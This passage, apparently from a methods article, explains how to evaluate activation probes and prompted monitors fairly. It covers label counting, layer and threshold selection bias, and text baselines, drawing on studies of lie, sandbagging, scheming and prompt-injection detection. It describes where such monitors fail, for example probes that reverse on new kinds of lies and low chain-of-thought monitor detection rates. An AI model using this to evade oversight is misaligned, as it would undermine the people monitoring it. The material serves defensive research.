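In their tests of imbalance, CCS did much worse than with balanced data when every training solution was correct, as the calculation above predicts. When every solution was incorrect, it did as well or better, which the calculation does not explain. For detecting malicious computer commands, with a training set that was at least 99% safe, no unsupervised method exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. A probe on Llama 3.1 70B trained only on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger reached 0.87. The same approach reached only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

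### How many examples a probe needs

Developers will probably have plenty of examples of harmless behaviour and very few of sabotage. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* tested this situation with one to ten positive examples. Adding 1,750 legitimate emails to a few spam emails raised AUROC by 0.045 over a balanced training set, on average across the five best probe types. Adding 340 honest replies to a few dishonest ones from MASK raised it by 0.055. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the benefit almost disappeared. The extra negatives take little effort to collect, but they are still labels, because someone has to be fairly sure that they are negative.

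Doubling the positives with examples that a language model wrote also helped, about as much as doubling the real ones. Ten or twenty times as many synthetic examples made the probes worse, possibly because they learned the language model's writing style.

The paper kept only cases that the probed model could answer correctly, so that the probes would detect dishonesty rather than ignorance. For the spam task, this meant asking the model whether each email was spam and discarding the emails it misclassified, including those in the evaluation set. A grey-box detector that uses the model's scores for "Yes" and "No" on that same question would therefore have an AUROC of 1 on the remaining emails. The filter is reasonable for studying how many examples a probe needs, but a probe can't outperform a prompted model on a test set that contains only the prompted model's correct answers.

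In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) asked why some properties need more examples than others. Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 synthetic conversations for three properties: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm someone, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. The median half-gain size, the number of examples that gives a probe half of its eventual improvement, was 22 for the first two properties and 164 for instruction following.

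Instruction following had a larger half-gain size mainly because training on one kind of case prepared the probe less well for other kinds. Probes trained on a single kind of case scored 0.80 on the other kinds for instruction following, compared with 0.86 for harmful replies and 0.98 for high-stakes situations. For example, a probe that has learned to spot unjustified refusals may not recognise a reply that contradicts a document the user supplied. When the training examples matched the test set in kind, instruction following was not much harder, with a half-gain size of about 11, compared with 7 for the other two properties. Training sets that didn't cover every kind of case accounted for 79% of the gap in half-gain size between instruction following and the other properties on synthetic data, and 66% on real data.

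Checkervarty gives a rule of thumb for the size of a mixed training set. If a property covers K kinds of case and T is the average AUROC when a probe trained on one kind is tested on another, a mixed set needs about 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T) times as many examples as a single kind would. With six kinds and T = 0.80, that gives a factor of 3. The measured factor for instruction following was about 5, so the rule is only a rough guide.

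The training example counts do not include all the supervision the probes received. Each training run stopped when performance peaked on a separate labelled set from the same sources as the test data. These sets had 1,908 examples for high-stakes situations, 290 for harmful replies and 404 for instruction following, so a probe with "10 examples" could draw on hundreds more. The more detailed prompts for generating training data also described the kinds of conversation in the test sets. For instruction following, that description raised AUROC by 0.14 to 0.18 with three of the four generating models. The same description could easily have been added to a monitor's prompt.

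### When test lies differ from training lies

A probe's results on held-out examples of familiar types of lie are weak evidence of how well it will detect new types. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained probes to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. For familiar types of lie, access to one hidden layer was crucial, while more data and larger probes helped modestly. For types absent from training, access to more layers did not always improve detection, although larger probes continued to help.

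In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), five deception probes had AUROCs between 0.571 and 0.722 on data unlike their training data. Their recall at a 1% false positive rate was only 1.8% to 7.5%.

The activations may still contain the information the probe needs. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B with deceptive roleplay and tested it on three other datasets. In two of them a model hides insider trading, and the third covers sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

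| Test set | Probe trained on roleplay | Probe trained on the test set's own kind |
|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, written report | 0.706 | 0.936 |
| Insider trading, follow-up question | 0.874 | 0.950 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 |

Yoo and Skapars then restricted the roleplay probe to between 8 and 15 directions in activation space, and its AUROC rose to 0.929 on the written reports and 0.832 on sandbagging. They still fitted the probe's weights on roleplay alone, but they chose the directions using labels from the new datasets, so counting only training labels would be misleading. When a language model instead used the roleplay examples to choose directions that seemed likely to generalise, the scores were 0.881 and 0.662.

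Some probes do worse than chance on new lies. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports "striking anti-transfer" when probes trained on synthetic lies were tested on lies told under a particular kind of pressure, and suggests that the mismatch between training and test data contributed. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, uses a simple game to show how the labels alone can allow such a reversal. The system prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival.

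Suppose we train a probe for the secret bit using only conversations with allies, where the true bit is always the answer the model is supposed to give. The probe can fit the labels by tracking either the true bit or the prescribed answer. In conversations with rivals, the two are always opposite, so a probe that tracks the prescribed answer will rank the cases backwards. In these conversations, its AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer add up to one.

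For a version of Gemma 2 9B that had learned to lie to rivals every time, the ally-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.006. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations. The second probe had labelled lies and about twice as many examples. Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers of examples, so we can't say how much each difference contributed. The bit was also written in the prompt, so a text reader could have found it without a probe. The experiment shows how a probe's ranking can reverse, but gives no evidence of a gain from using the model's internals.

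Checking the probe on more honest conversations would not have exposed the problem. In a related test on Llama 3.1 8B, Jayabahu needed labelled lies to distinguish two probes that were both perfectly accurate with allies. With rivals, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

Reversing the sign of a probe that scores 0.006 would make it nearly perfect, but knowing to reverse it also requires labelled lies of the new kind. A comparison with text methods therefore has to set the sign using the training data, and it should test both methods under the same change from training to test data. Fine-tuned text detectors can also fail under such changes.

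### What counts as a label

All of the following give a method information about the right answers, and a comparison should list them for both sides:

- Annotations by people or models. These include the negative examples and any labelled set used to stop training, pick a layer or set the sign. An annotation that a language model produced still counts, even if it cost almost nothing.
- Instructions that induce the behaviour. "Pretend you are a deceptive person" labels every activation that follows it. A text method can use the same instruction to generate lies for training, or take it as part of a monitor's prompt. If researchers tried 57 instructions and kept the best, the labels they used to choose it count as well.
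- The construction of pairs. A contrast pair carries the knowledge that exactly one of two texts has the property, even when nobody has recorded which. A text method should receive both texts and be allowed to compare them.
- Filtering and balancing. Keeping only the cases where the model knows the answer, where two judges agree, or where "Yes" is right half of the time requires some knowledge of the answers. The filter should apply equally to every method's training data, and it should not use one competitor's mistakes to decide which test cases remain.

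## Choosing the layer, token, prompt and threshold

Using labels to choose a probe's layer, tokens and threshold can raise its reported score for two reasons. Some settings work better than others, and the highest score is usually also partly due to luck. Testing on examples that were not used to choose the settings removes the effect of luck but keeps the real improvement. A fair comparison therefore also requires a similar opportunity to tune the rival method's settings.

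### The best of 80 layers

Suppose a model has 80 layers, and a probe at any of them would have an AUROC of 0.70 on an unlimited supply of test cases. A researcher tests all 80 probes on the same 100 positive and 100 negative cases and reports the best. The Hanley–McNeil formula gives the standard error of each measured AUROC, which is the typical size of its random error:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₊ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₋ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₊n₋)

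Here A is the true AUROC, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative cases, Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). With A = 0.70, Q₁ is 0.538 and Q₂ is 0.576, so SE² = (0.21 + 99 × 0.0485 + 99 × 0.0865) / 10,000 ≈ 0.00136. The standard error is about 0.037.

If the 80 errors were independent and roughly normal, the largest would average 2.43 standard errors above zero. The best layer would then have a reported AUROC of about 0.79 instead of 0.70.

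In practice the errors are correlated. All the probes score the same 200 cases, so an unusually hard set of cases lowers every layer's score. Each layer also makes a fairly small change to the residual stream, so probes at neighbouring layers rank the cases similarly. We can split each error into a part shared by all layers and a part specific to one layer. The shared part moves every score equally, so it can't affect which layer scores highest. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the specific part has a standard error of SE × √(1 − ρ), and the inflation shrinks by the same factor.

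| Settings tried | Inflation with independent errors | Inflation with ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 80 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

The inflation grows slowly with the number of settings, but combining even a few choices produces many settings. Eighty layers, four ways of pooling tokens and three penalties make 960. Enlarging the test set reduces the inflation more than trying fewer settings does. With 1,000 cases of each kind, the independent-error figure for 80 layers falls from 0.09 to 0.03. The inflation is also smaller when one layer is clearly better than the rest, because luck then rarely affects which layer is chosen.

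Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) measured the effect of choosing a layer by its test score in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, which studies models trained on brain recordings instead of text. They compared the layer with the best test score to the layer chosen on separate validation data. The test-selected layer scored 0.034 higher on average and up to 0.191 higher. In 9 of 36 comparisons, selecting on the test set changed whether an inner layer beat the output layer. These differences somewhat overstate the role of luck, because the layer chosen on validation data is sometimes really worse.

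### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation lets a small dataset serve for training, selection and testing without using the same example for two of these jobs at once:

1. Split the labelled examples into five outer folds, keeping related examples, such as both halves of a contrast pair, in the same fold.
2. Set one outer fold aside.
3. Split the remaining examples into inner folds. For every combination of settings, train on all but one inner fold and score the one left out. Repeat this for each inner fold and average the scores.
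4. Choose the combination with the highest average, and refit the probe with those settings on everything except the outer fold.
5. Score the refitted probe once on the outer fold.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the other outer folds, and average the five results.

Any other step that learns from the data, such as rescaling the activations, also belongs inside the loop. The result applies to the whole procedure of choosing settings and then training, which may well select different layers in different folds.

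*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) used a probe to predict whether a model's code for each of 444 programming tasks would pass its tests, based on activations from before the model wrote any code. It used nested validation with 50 random outer splits, and the inner loop chose among eight layers and five penalties. The inner loop picked layer 30 in 16 splits, layer 29 in 13 and layer 33 in 8. The choice of layer made little difference, since all eight layers had cross-validated AUROCs between 0.873 and 0.878.

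The final AUROC was 0.881, with a reported 95% interval of ±0.008. Nested cross-validation removes selection bias, but not the uncertainty from having only 444 tasks, and the reported interval only measures variation across 50 splits of those tasks. The Hanley–McNeil formula, applied to the 178 tasks the model passed and the 266 it failed, gives an interval of about ±0.035.

Selection doesn't always require nested cross-validation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used it to choose the penalty for probes that it tested on the task they were trained on. For a final probe fitted to all of a task's data, the paper chose the penalty by ordinary cross-validation, which was harmless because it tested that probe only on other tasks.

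The inflation can also be negligible. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) found that nested and ordinary layer selection agreed to within 0.001. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), ordinary cross-validation scored 0.005 higher than nested on one model and 0.026 lower on another, while scores varied by about 0.04 to 0.05 between folds. This is weaker evidence about layers, because the inner loop searched only over the number of dimensions the probe used. So we shouldn't subtract a standard 0.09 from the score of every paper that reports its best layer. The only way to know the inflation in a particular study is to run both nested and ordinary selection.

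### How recent papers choose a layer

The simplest safe practice is to choose the layer using only training data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* compared all 32 layers by cross-validation on its training set, as McKenzie and colleagues had done for probes of high-stakes conversations. It then tested the probes on other datasets, so the choice of layer could not inflate those scores.

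A layer chosen using training data can still be a poor one. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested probes on models playing characters such as flat-earthers. They chose the earliest layer with the highest AUROC on held-out training data. For a probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions, this was layer 4 of 80. The word "dishonest" in the prompt probably separates the training classes almost perfectly at any depth, so even an early layer can reach the highest AUROC.

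Von Klinski and colleagues therefore chose that probe's layer using a separate set of labelled role-play lies, which gave layer 22. The change of layer raised the probe's AUROC on the characters' replies by 0.217, from 0.645 to 0.862, even though the extra labels were not used to train its weights. On a harder test, where true and false replies followed the same character prompt, the change lowered the AUROC from 0.472 to 0.438.

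Fixing the layer in advance avoids selecting it on the test set. *Beyond Liars' Bench* used two depths from earlier papers, 20% and 66% of the way through the model, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* used a single middle layer. A depth taken from an earlier paper is independent of the test labels only if that paper did not choose it on the same benchmark.

Researchers can also combine layers. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) probe for harmful requests using activations from all layers at once. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) chose probe layers using labels from the base model and averaged another readout over a range of layers fixed in advance.

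Some papers let test results influence the choice. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tuned its probes by their average AUROC across domains and reported results for the best-performing layer. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) chose layers by validation AUROC, but considered only layers with statistically significant results on the test set. That filter probably changed little, because a layer near chance on the test set would rarely have had the highest validation AUROC.

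Reporting the best layer can also make noise look like a pattern. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) found that the last layer was never the best in eight combinations of model and type of bias, and that its AUROC was 0.9 to 6.0 points below the best layer's. The two models have 12 layers each, so if all layers were equally good and the eight results independent, there would still be about a 50% chance that the last layer was never the best. Layer 1 or 2 was the best in five of the eight, which is much harder to explain by chance. The paper recommends scanning the layers of each new model, which takes little computation but does use labels.

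### Activation type, pooling and response format

The layer is often the least important choice. He et al. compared probes on the residual stream with probes on the separate outputs of the attention and feed-forward steps, using log-space AUROC, a version of AUROC that gives more weight to low false positive rates. For requests about chemical weapons, feed-forward activations beat the residual stream by 12 points on Llama 3.1, 6.6 on Qwen3 and 10.9 on Gemma 2. For biological requests, the best activation type beat the residual stream by only 1.5 to 3.6 points, and which type was best depended on the model.

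A 12-point difference can reverse a comparison with a text method. On the chemical requests, the Llama 3.1 probe scored 76.3 and a fine-tuned language model scored 66.4. With residual-stream activations, the probe would have scored about 64, below the fine-tuned model. He and colleagues state that they chose the activation type "based on empirical performance", but they don't specify which data they used. Gaps this consistent across three models are very unlikely to be due to luck, so feed-forward activations are probably better here. But the probe's lead depends on a search over activation types, so a fair comparison would need a comparable search over the fine-tuned model's settings.

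How a probe pools tokens also affects its performance. *Grounding Probes* (2026) looked for unsupported claims by running replies through a separate observer model and probing its activations. Averaging over all tokens in the reply beat reading one token in all 28 combinations of layer and observer. The averaged probes reached AUROCs of 0.733 to 0.803, against 0.632 to 0.703 for the second-last token. The paper used the single-token probes' own best layers, which favoured them, but they still trailed by at least 0.100. It is good practice to let any selection bias favour the competing method, because a remaining lead is then more convincing.

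The format of the training examples can matter even more. Von Klinski and colleagues trained one probe on plain factual statements and another on the same statements presented as the model's replies in a chat. The second probe also read the token that ends the reply instead of the last token of the statement. On the characters' replies, the first probe had an AUROC of 0.628 and the second had 0.899. Both probes had the same facts and true-or-false labels, so the whole increase came from matching the test format.

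*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that changing the prompt's wording could also lower a probe's AUROC and recall. The largest drops were mostly on four-choice questions with minimal prompts.

How much each of these choices appears to matter depends on which options a study includes. Natarajan and colleagues analyzed 2,000 deception probes and found that the choice of tokens explained only 0.6% of the variance in AUROC on Gemma 2 and 0.3% on Llama 3.3, far less than the choice of instruction pair. But all their token options came from the reply or the chat template, and on Gemma they tried only three layers, all from the middle or later part of the model. With a wider range of options, the choices of token and layer might well have explained more of the variance.

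The spread of results across settings is more informative than the best result. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) tested probes that detect whether an agent has read a planted instruction. The 24 combinations of probe type, features and layer had AUROCs from 0.810 to 0.972. The default linear probe averaged 0.964 across four layers, so reporting only its best layer would have raised the reported AUROC by 0.008.

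### Prompts and follow-up questions

A prompted monitor has no weights to fit, but someone still has to write its prompt, choose the language model that reads it and perhaps choose a follow-up question for the suspect model. If they use labels to make these choices, the monitor's score measures B(n), the black-box method's performance with n labels, rather than B(0).

Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, show how much choosing a prompt and model on labelled data can contribute. They tried 15 prompts with three language models on 1,000 labelled synthetic transcripts, then tested the best combinations on 7,500 transcripts from more realistic environments. Their metric is the area under the curve at false positive rates below 20%, rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0.1 is chance. The combination selected on one synthetic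 dataset scored 0.853, and the one selected on another scored 0.866. Rewriting the prompts further usually didn't improve the monitors and sometimes made them worse.

In a smaller experiment with one open model, choosing the best of 15 prompts raised the score by 0.19 over an untuned baseline. Not all of that gain comes from labels. Language models wrote most of the prompts, and a typical one might already beat the baseline. The average score of the 15 prompts estimates what someone would get by picking one without labels, so the gain from selecting with labels is the chosen prompt's score minus that average.

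Storf and colleagues found that the ranking of their prompts became stable at around 1,000 transcripts. With 50 labels, the prompt that scored best would often do so by chance. Nested cross-validation takes little extra compute for prompts, because a monitor's score for a transcript does not depend on the fold. Researchers can run each prompt once on every transcript and use the saved scores for all the selection.

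Averaging one method's score over settings while selecting a setting for the other biases the comparison. *Confidence Without Cause* reports the prompted monitor's AUROC as a mean over settings, but the probe's AUROC from a single layer. The mean is a reasonable estimate of B(0), but it probably understates how well the monitor could do if someone chose its settings using the probe's labels.

Searching over prompts does not always find a better one. The Gemini researchers tried eight alternatives to their monitor's prompt, saw no significant improvement and kept the original. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) tested monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs that something in the prompt had subtly influenced its answer. It reported results for all five monitor configurations, which varied the prompt and the judge model. Detection rates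 ranged from 4% to 23% in one setting and from 14% to 20% in another. When a case counted as detected if any of the five flagged it, the rates were still only 27% and 21%. With every configuration reported, poor wording is a much less likely explanation for the monitors' weakness.

Follow-up questions need the same treatment as prompts. Some lie detectors ask the model "Did you lie?" after its reply and judge its answer or the activations behind it. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) set aside 3,000 examples for tuning their detectors. These examples used different questions and instructions to lie from the test set. Half of the instructions to lie told the model to keep up the lie when challenged. Without such cases, a follow-up question could look effective simply because the models confessed.

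### Thresholds

Setting the threshold on the test data can inflate recall at 1% false positives. Suppose a test set has 100 negative cases, and a researcher uses the lowest threshold that flags only one of them, for a measured false positive rate of 1%. A new negative case is equally likely to fall into any of the 101 gaps between and around the old scores, and two of those gaps lie above the second-highest score. The expected false positive rate on new cases is therefore 2/101, or about 2%, which is twice the rate reported alongside the recall. With 1,000 negatives and ten flagged, the expected rate is 11/1,001, or about 1.1%.

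Mistakes in setting the threshold can have a much larger effect than this. Apollo Research reported that its deception probe had a recall of at least 96% at a 1% false positive rate. When Cooney and colleagues replicated the work, they found a discrepancy in the released code for setting the threshold. Correcting it lowered recall to 73.2%.

The Gemini researchers set each probe's threshold on validation data from a different distribution than the test data, which guards against this kind of optimism. Their prompted monitor returned a verdict with no adjustable threshold, so they could use the validation labels to balance missed attacks against false alarms only for the probes. Asking the monitor for a score would allow the same adjustment. Storf and colleagues found that scores from 1 to 10 worked significantly better than yes-or-no verdicts at low false positive rates.

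A shift in threshold can also look like a change in ability. In *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), adding labelled examples to a monitor's prompt could reduce missed cases, but often by substantially increasing false alarms. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained a model to decide when to join a conversation. When the training data contained too many moments that called for speaking, the model's F1 score, which depends on the threshold, fell, while its AUROC stayed almost the same. The model was still about as good at distinguishing moments to speak from moments to stay silent, but it spoke too readily.

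## Simple text classifiers trained on the same labels

The labelled texts used to train a probe can also be used to train a text classifier. Fitting a classifier to the words of those texts, with the same training, validation and test splits, gives a first estimate of B(n), the black-box method's performance with n labels. This control usually takes seconds to run on a laptop.

### Turning text into features

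TF-IDF gives each word in a text the value

count × log(N/d)

where count is the number of times the word occurs in the text, N is the number of training texts, and d is the number of training texts that contain the word. A word that occurs in every training text gets log(1) = 0. Logistic regression then fits one weight per word. Many studies also count pairs of words, or fragments of three to five characters, which catch misspellings and word endings.

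Naive Bayes counts how often each word, or short sequence of words (an n-gram), occurs in each class. It then multiplies the odds:

P(harmful | text) / P(harmless | text) = [P(harmful) / P(harmless)] × ∏ [P(word | harmful) / P(word | harmless)]

The product treats words as if they occurred independently within each class. They don't, but the classifier often works well anyway.

A sentence embedding is a single vector that a language model, usually a small one, computes for a whole text. "Buy a ticket" and "purchase a ticket" share few words but get similar vectors. Logistic regression on these vectors follows the same steps as a probe, except that the vectors come from a model unrelated to the one under study.

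Hand-made features are properties that a researcher suspects might reveal the label, such as length, the number of hedging words, or whether a question mentions a year. Villuri and colleagues used ten similar features of a model's answer.

The vocabulary and word weighting must be based on the training texts alone, like any other step that learns from the data. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026) follows this rule in each cross-validation fold.

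### A dataset whose labels leak through vocabulary

Suppose one person writes four harmful requests and another writes four harmless ones:

| Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|
| Write a tutorial on making a bomb | How do I bake bread |
| Write a tutorial on stealing a car | How do I repair a car |
| Write a tutorial on forging a passport | How do I renew a passport |
| Write a tutorial on poisoning a dog | How do I train a dog |

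TF-IDF gives "bomb" a value of log(8/1) = 2.08 and "tutorial" only log(8/4) = 0.69. Logistic regression will still rely heavily on "tutorial" and the other words of the two opening phrases, because "tutorial" separates all eight training texts and "bomb" helps with only one. If the same two people write the test set, the classifier will be nearly perfect even on topics absent from the training set.

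A naive Bayes classifier can misclassify requests when the phrasing changes. With one added to every count so that no probability is zero, "tutorial" has a probability of 5/48 in the harmful class and 1/43 in the harmless class, which multiplies the odds of harm by about 4.5. The classifier labels "Write a tutorial on baking bread" harmful at odds of 81 to 1 and "How do I make a bomb" harmless at odds of 48 to 1.

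A probe trained on these eight requests would probably also score perfectly on a test set written by the same two authors. It might detect harm or the phrase "Write a tutorial on", and the test set can't show which because the two always occur together. If the probe and the word counts tie, then this dataset can't demonstrate a need for internals. The probe could still be detecting more than words, since two classifiers can get the same score using different features.

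### When word counts match or beat the probe

Real datasets of harmful prompts have much the same problem. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) paired one set of malicious prompts with one set of benign prompts and held out 20% of the data for testing. Probes on the last token's activations had accuracies above 98%. With the same splits, naive Bayes on sequences of one to three words had accuracies of 84% to 100%, mostly above 95%. These results are close, but a classifier that is 95% accurate makes more than twice as many errors as one that is 98% accurate, which would matter to a service that can tolerate few false alarms.

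Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the malicious prompts while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts as malicious. When GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless prompts, the probes' accuracy on two of the datasets rose to between 83% and 100%. Unlike the near-tie alone, these results are direct evidence that the probes relied on phrasing.

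The probes also failed on malicious prompts from new sources. One probe on Gemma 3 27B flagged only 16.5% of the malicious prompts in one new dataset, but 21% of the benign prompts in another. Moving the threshold might not have helped, because the probe flagged benign prompts more often than malicious ones at that threshold.

Wang and colleagues conclude that probes learn superficial patterns instead of harmfulness. The training data is probably much of the reason, because it didn't separate the two. Adding some of the harmless lookalikes as negative examples would have given both the probes and naive Bayes cases where the patterns appear without harmfulness.

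Readers can also misread a near-tie as evidence for internals. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) uses conversations in which a user pushes back on a model's answer, labeled by whether the model gives in. There were 500 conversations with each label for each model and type of sycophancy.

| Model and type of sycophancy | TF-IDF AUROC | Probe AUROC |
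|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, facts | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 3 12B, opinions | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, opinions | 0.84 | 0.92 |

Baez and colleagues infer from the gaps that the activations, particularly Llama's, must capture at least some structure "not recoverable from text alone". The labeling method contradicts this, because GPT-5 assigned each label by reading the conversation. The labels therefore depend on context, but at least one model can recover them from text. The comparison was also uneven, because TF-IDF received only the model's final response, while the probe used an activation taken after the whole conversation.

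Some of the gaps may also be due to chance. Each test split had about 100 conversations, for which the Hanley–McNeil formula gives a standard error of about 0.03 at an AUROC of 0.92. Averaging over five splits reduces the error, but chance could still easily produce gaps of 0.01 or 0.02. The 0.08 gap is more likely to be real, and it shows that the probe beat word counts.

Classifiers based on word counts sometimes outperform probes. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) used 14,425 graded medical claims to train probes on 22 language models. The probes predicted the strength of the evidence behind a claim on a four-level scale. Their median AUROC was 0.718 and the best reached 0.757, while a TF-IDF classifier trained on the same claims reached 0.789.

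When asked to grade the evidence, the models had a median accuracy of 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, while the probes had a median accuracy of 47%. A word counter trained on the same labels, with no access to the models, did better than the probes, so the labels alone could account for the probes' whole advantage. Without this comparison, the gap between the probes and the prompted models would look like knowledge that the models have but fail to express.

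*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) found a similar pattern for judging whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. Probes and n-gram classifiers both separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not and often ranked the texts backwards.

Tayebi Arasteh also ran a form of conditional probing. A classifier given both the activations and the TF-IDF score had an AUROC 0.056 lower than TF-IDF alone, and it did not beat TF-IDF for any of the 22 models. A drop like this comes from overfitting, so it is only weak evidence that the activations contain nothing beyond what TF-IDF captures. The probes read only the last token of each claim and used a fixed penalty, so a better probe might have narrowed the gap.

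The result here depended on the choice of text baseline. The probes beat a classifier based on claim length, hedging and word rarity by 0.113. With only those hand-made features as a baseline, the study would have reported a clear advantage for using model internals.

### When the probe is ahead

The probe's lead is larger when a text's wording does not reliably indicate its label. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) predicted whether a user's query needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes anything in the world. A prediction counted as correct only if all three answers were right. The text classifiers and the probes were trained on the same 1,600 queries.

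| Method | Main test | Queries with misleading wording |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF on words and word pairs | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| TF-IDF with character fragments added | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| Sentence embeddings (E5) | 84.1% | 37.3% |
| Probes on four models | 92.5–94.8% | 58.2–62.3% |

In one misleading query, a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, and the user asks how many it lists. The query contains the answer, but the title suggests that live inventory must be looked up. Every method did worse on queries worded this way, and the probes' lead roughly tripled.

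In the main test, Llama 3.1 8B classified 68% of the queries correctly when prompted with four labelled examples, and its probe classified 94% correctly. The best text classifier reached 86%, so about 18 points of the 26-point gap came from labels, leaving 8 for access to the model's internals.

Those 8 points are an upper estimate, because E5 is much smaller and older than the models Choo and colleagues probed. Beating a weak text method doesn't show that a probe would beat a stronger one. *Forgotten Words* (2026), which uses TF-IDF to detect dementia from speech transcripts, interprets a weak score in the usual way, as a sign that the task needs "contextual modeling". But any capable language model can read words in context, so a weak TF-IDF score is a reason to try a better text method, such as a fine-tuned language model, before crediting the target model's internals.

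*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) compared a TF-IDF classifier with probes at sorting descriptions into ten emotions, where guessing gives 10%. TF-IDF scored 54.6%. A probe on the model's token embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before any layer has processed them, scored 54.5%, and a probe at layer 11 scored 63.6%. The probe's entire 9-point lead over TF-IDF therefore appeared while the model was combining the words.

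The layer-11 probe also needed fewer labels. With 80 examples per emotion it scored 58.7%, which is more than TF-IDF scored with 320.

Word counts can do better than probes on particular categories even when probes do better overall. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), probes were better overall than word counts at identifying the kinds of steps in a model's written reasoning, for all three models. Word counts did slightly better on steps that break a problem into parts, which models introduce with stock phrases.

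The size of the word baseline's vocabulary also matters. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* compares 46 linguistic features with 46 words, and the linguistic features performed better in all 27 classification settings. The paper cautions that this does not show that vocabulary is unimportant, because the word baseline was deliberately small.

A stricter approach is to try several text baselines and count only the margin over the best one. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) used four baselines: TF-IDF, numeric features of the question, those features plus its subject area, and all of these plus an annotator's category for the question, such as "obscure". The last baseline included information that is not in the text, which made it harder to beat.

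The probe predicted whether a model would refuse a question or answer it wrongly, before the model had written anything. It beat the best baseline by 7.4 percentage points on Qwen3 1.7B and 16.3 on Gemma 2 2B. On Llama 3.2 3B the margin was 2.2 points, which is within the variation between folds. When the probe predicted whether Qwen3 would answer correctly, the margin was only 2.4 points.

Kazei notes that the probe's score is the best of 29 layers and the baseline's score is the best of four methods. This favours the probe slightly, so margins of a point or two mean little. The margin on Gemma is much too large to explain this way. This is fairly good evidence that Gemma's activations contain information about whether it will refuse that these text features miss. A fine-tuned language model might still learn which questions Gemma tends to refuse.

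### How the text score depends on the number of labels

A word classifier has to learn each informative word from examples, so it usually improves for longer than a probe as labels are added. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, measured the AUROC of TF-IDF on three tasks with different numbers of labels:

| Labels | Toxicity | Sentiment | Jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.668 | 0.542 | 0.842 |
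| 100 | 0.740 | 0.614 | 0.934 |
| 500 | 0.836 | 0.710 | 0.967 |
| All | 0.904 | 0.845 | 0.982 |

Rare positives make the problem worse. Only about 7.5% of the toxicity examples are toxic, so a classifier trained on 500 labels has to learn the full range of abusive words from about 38 toxic texts.

A probe trained on Qwen 2.5 3B with 500 toxicity labels scored 0.896. A TF-IDF classifier scored 0.06 lower with the same 500 labels and slightly higher with all of the roughly 5,100 labels. On this task, using activations therefore helped about as much as having ten times as many labels. Whether that matters depends on how hard labels are to get. A developer can cheaply have a language model label 5,000 comments for toxicity, but perhaps no one has even 38 real examples of sabotage by an AI agent.

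On sentiment, by contrast, probes with 500 labels reached 0.958 on Qwen and 0.975 on Mistral 7B, and the Mistral probe with 25 labels matched TF-IDF with all 500. Lee and Kondor attribute this to how words combine, since "not bad" is praise although "bad" is not. Their TF-IDF counted pairs of words, so it could learn "not bad", but it couldn't follow a negation across a longer sentence.

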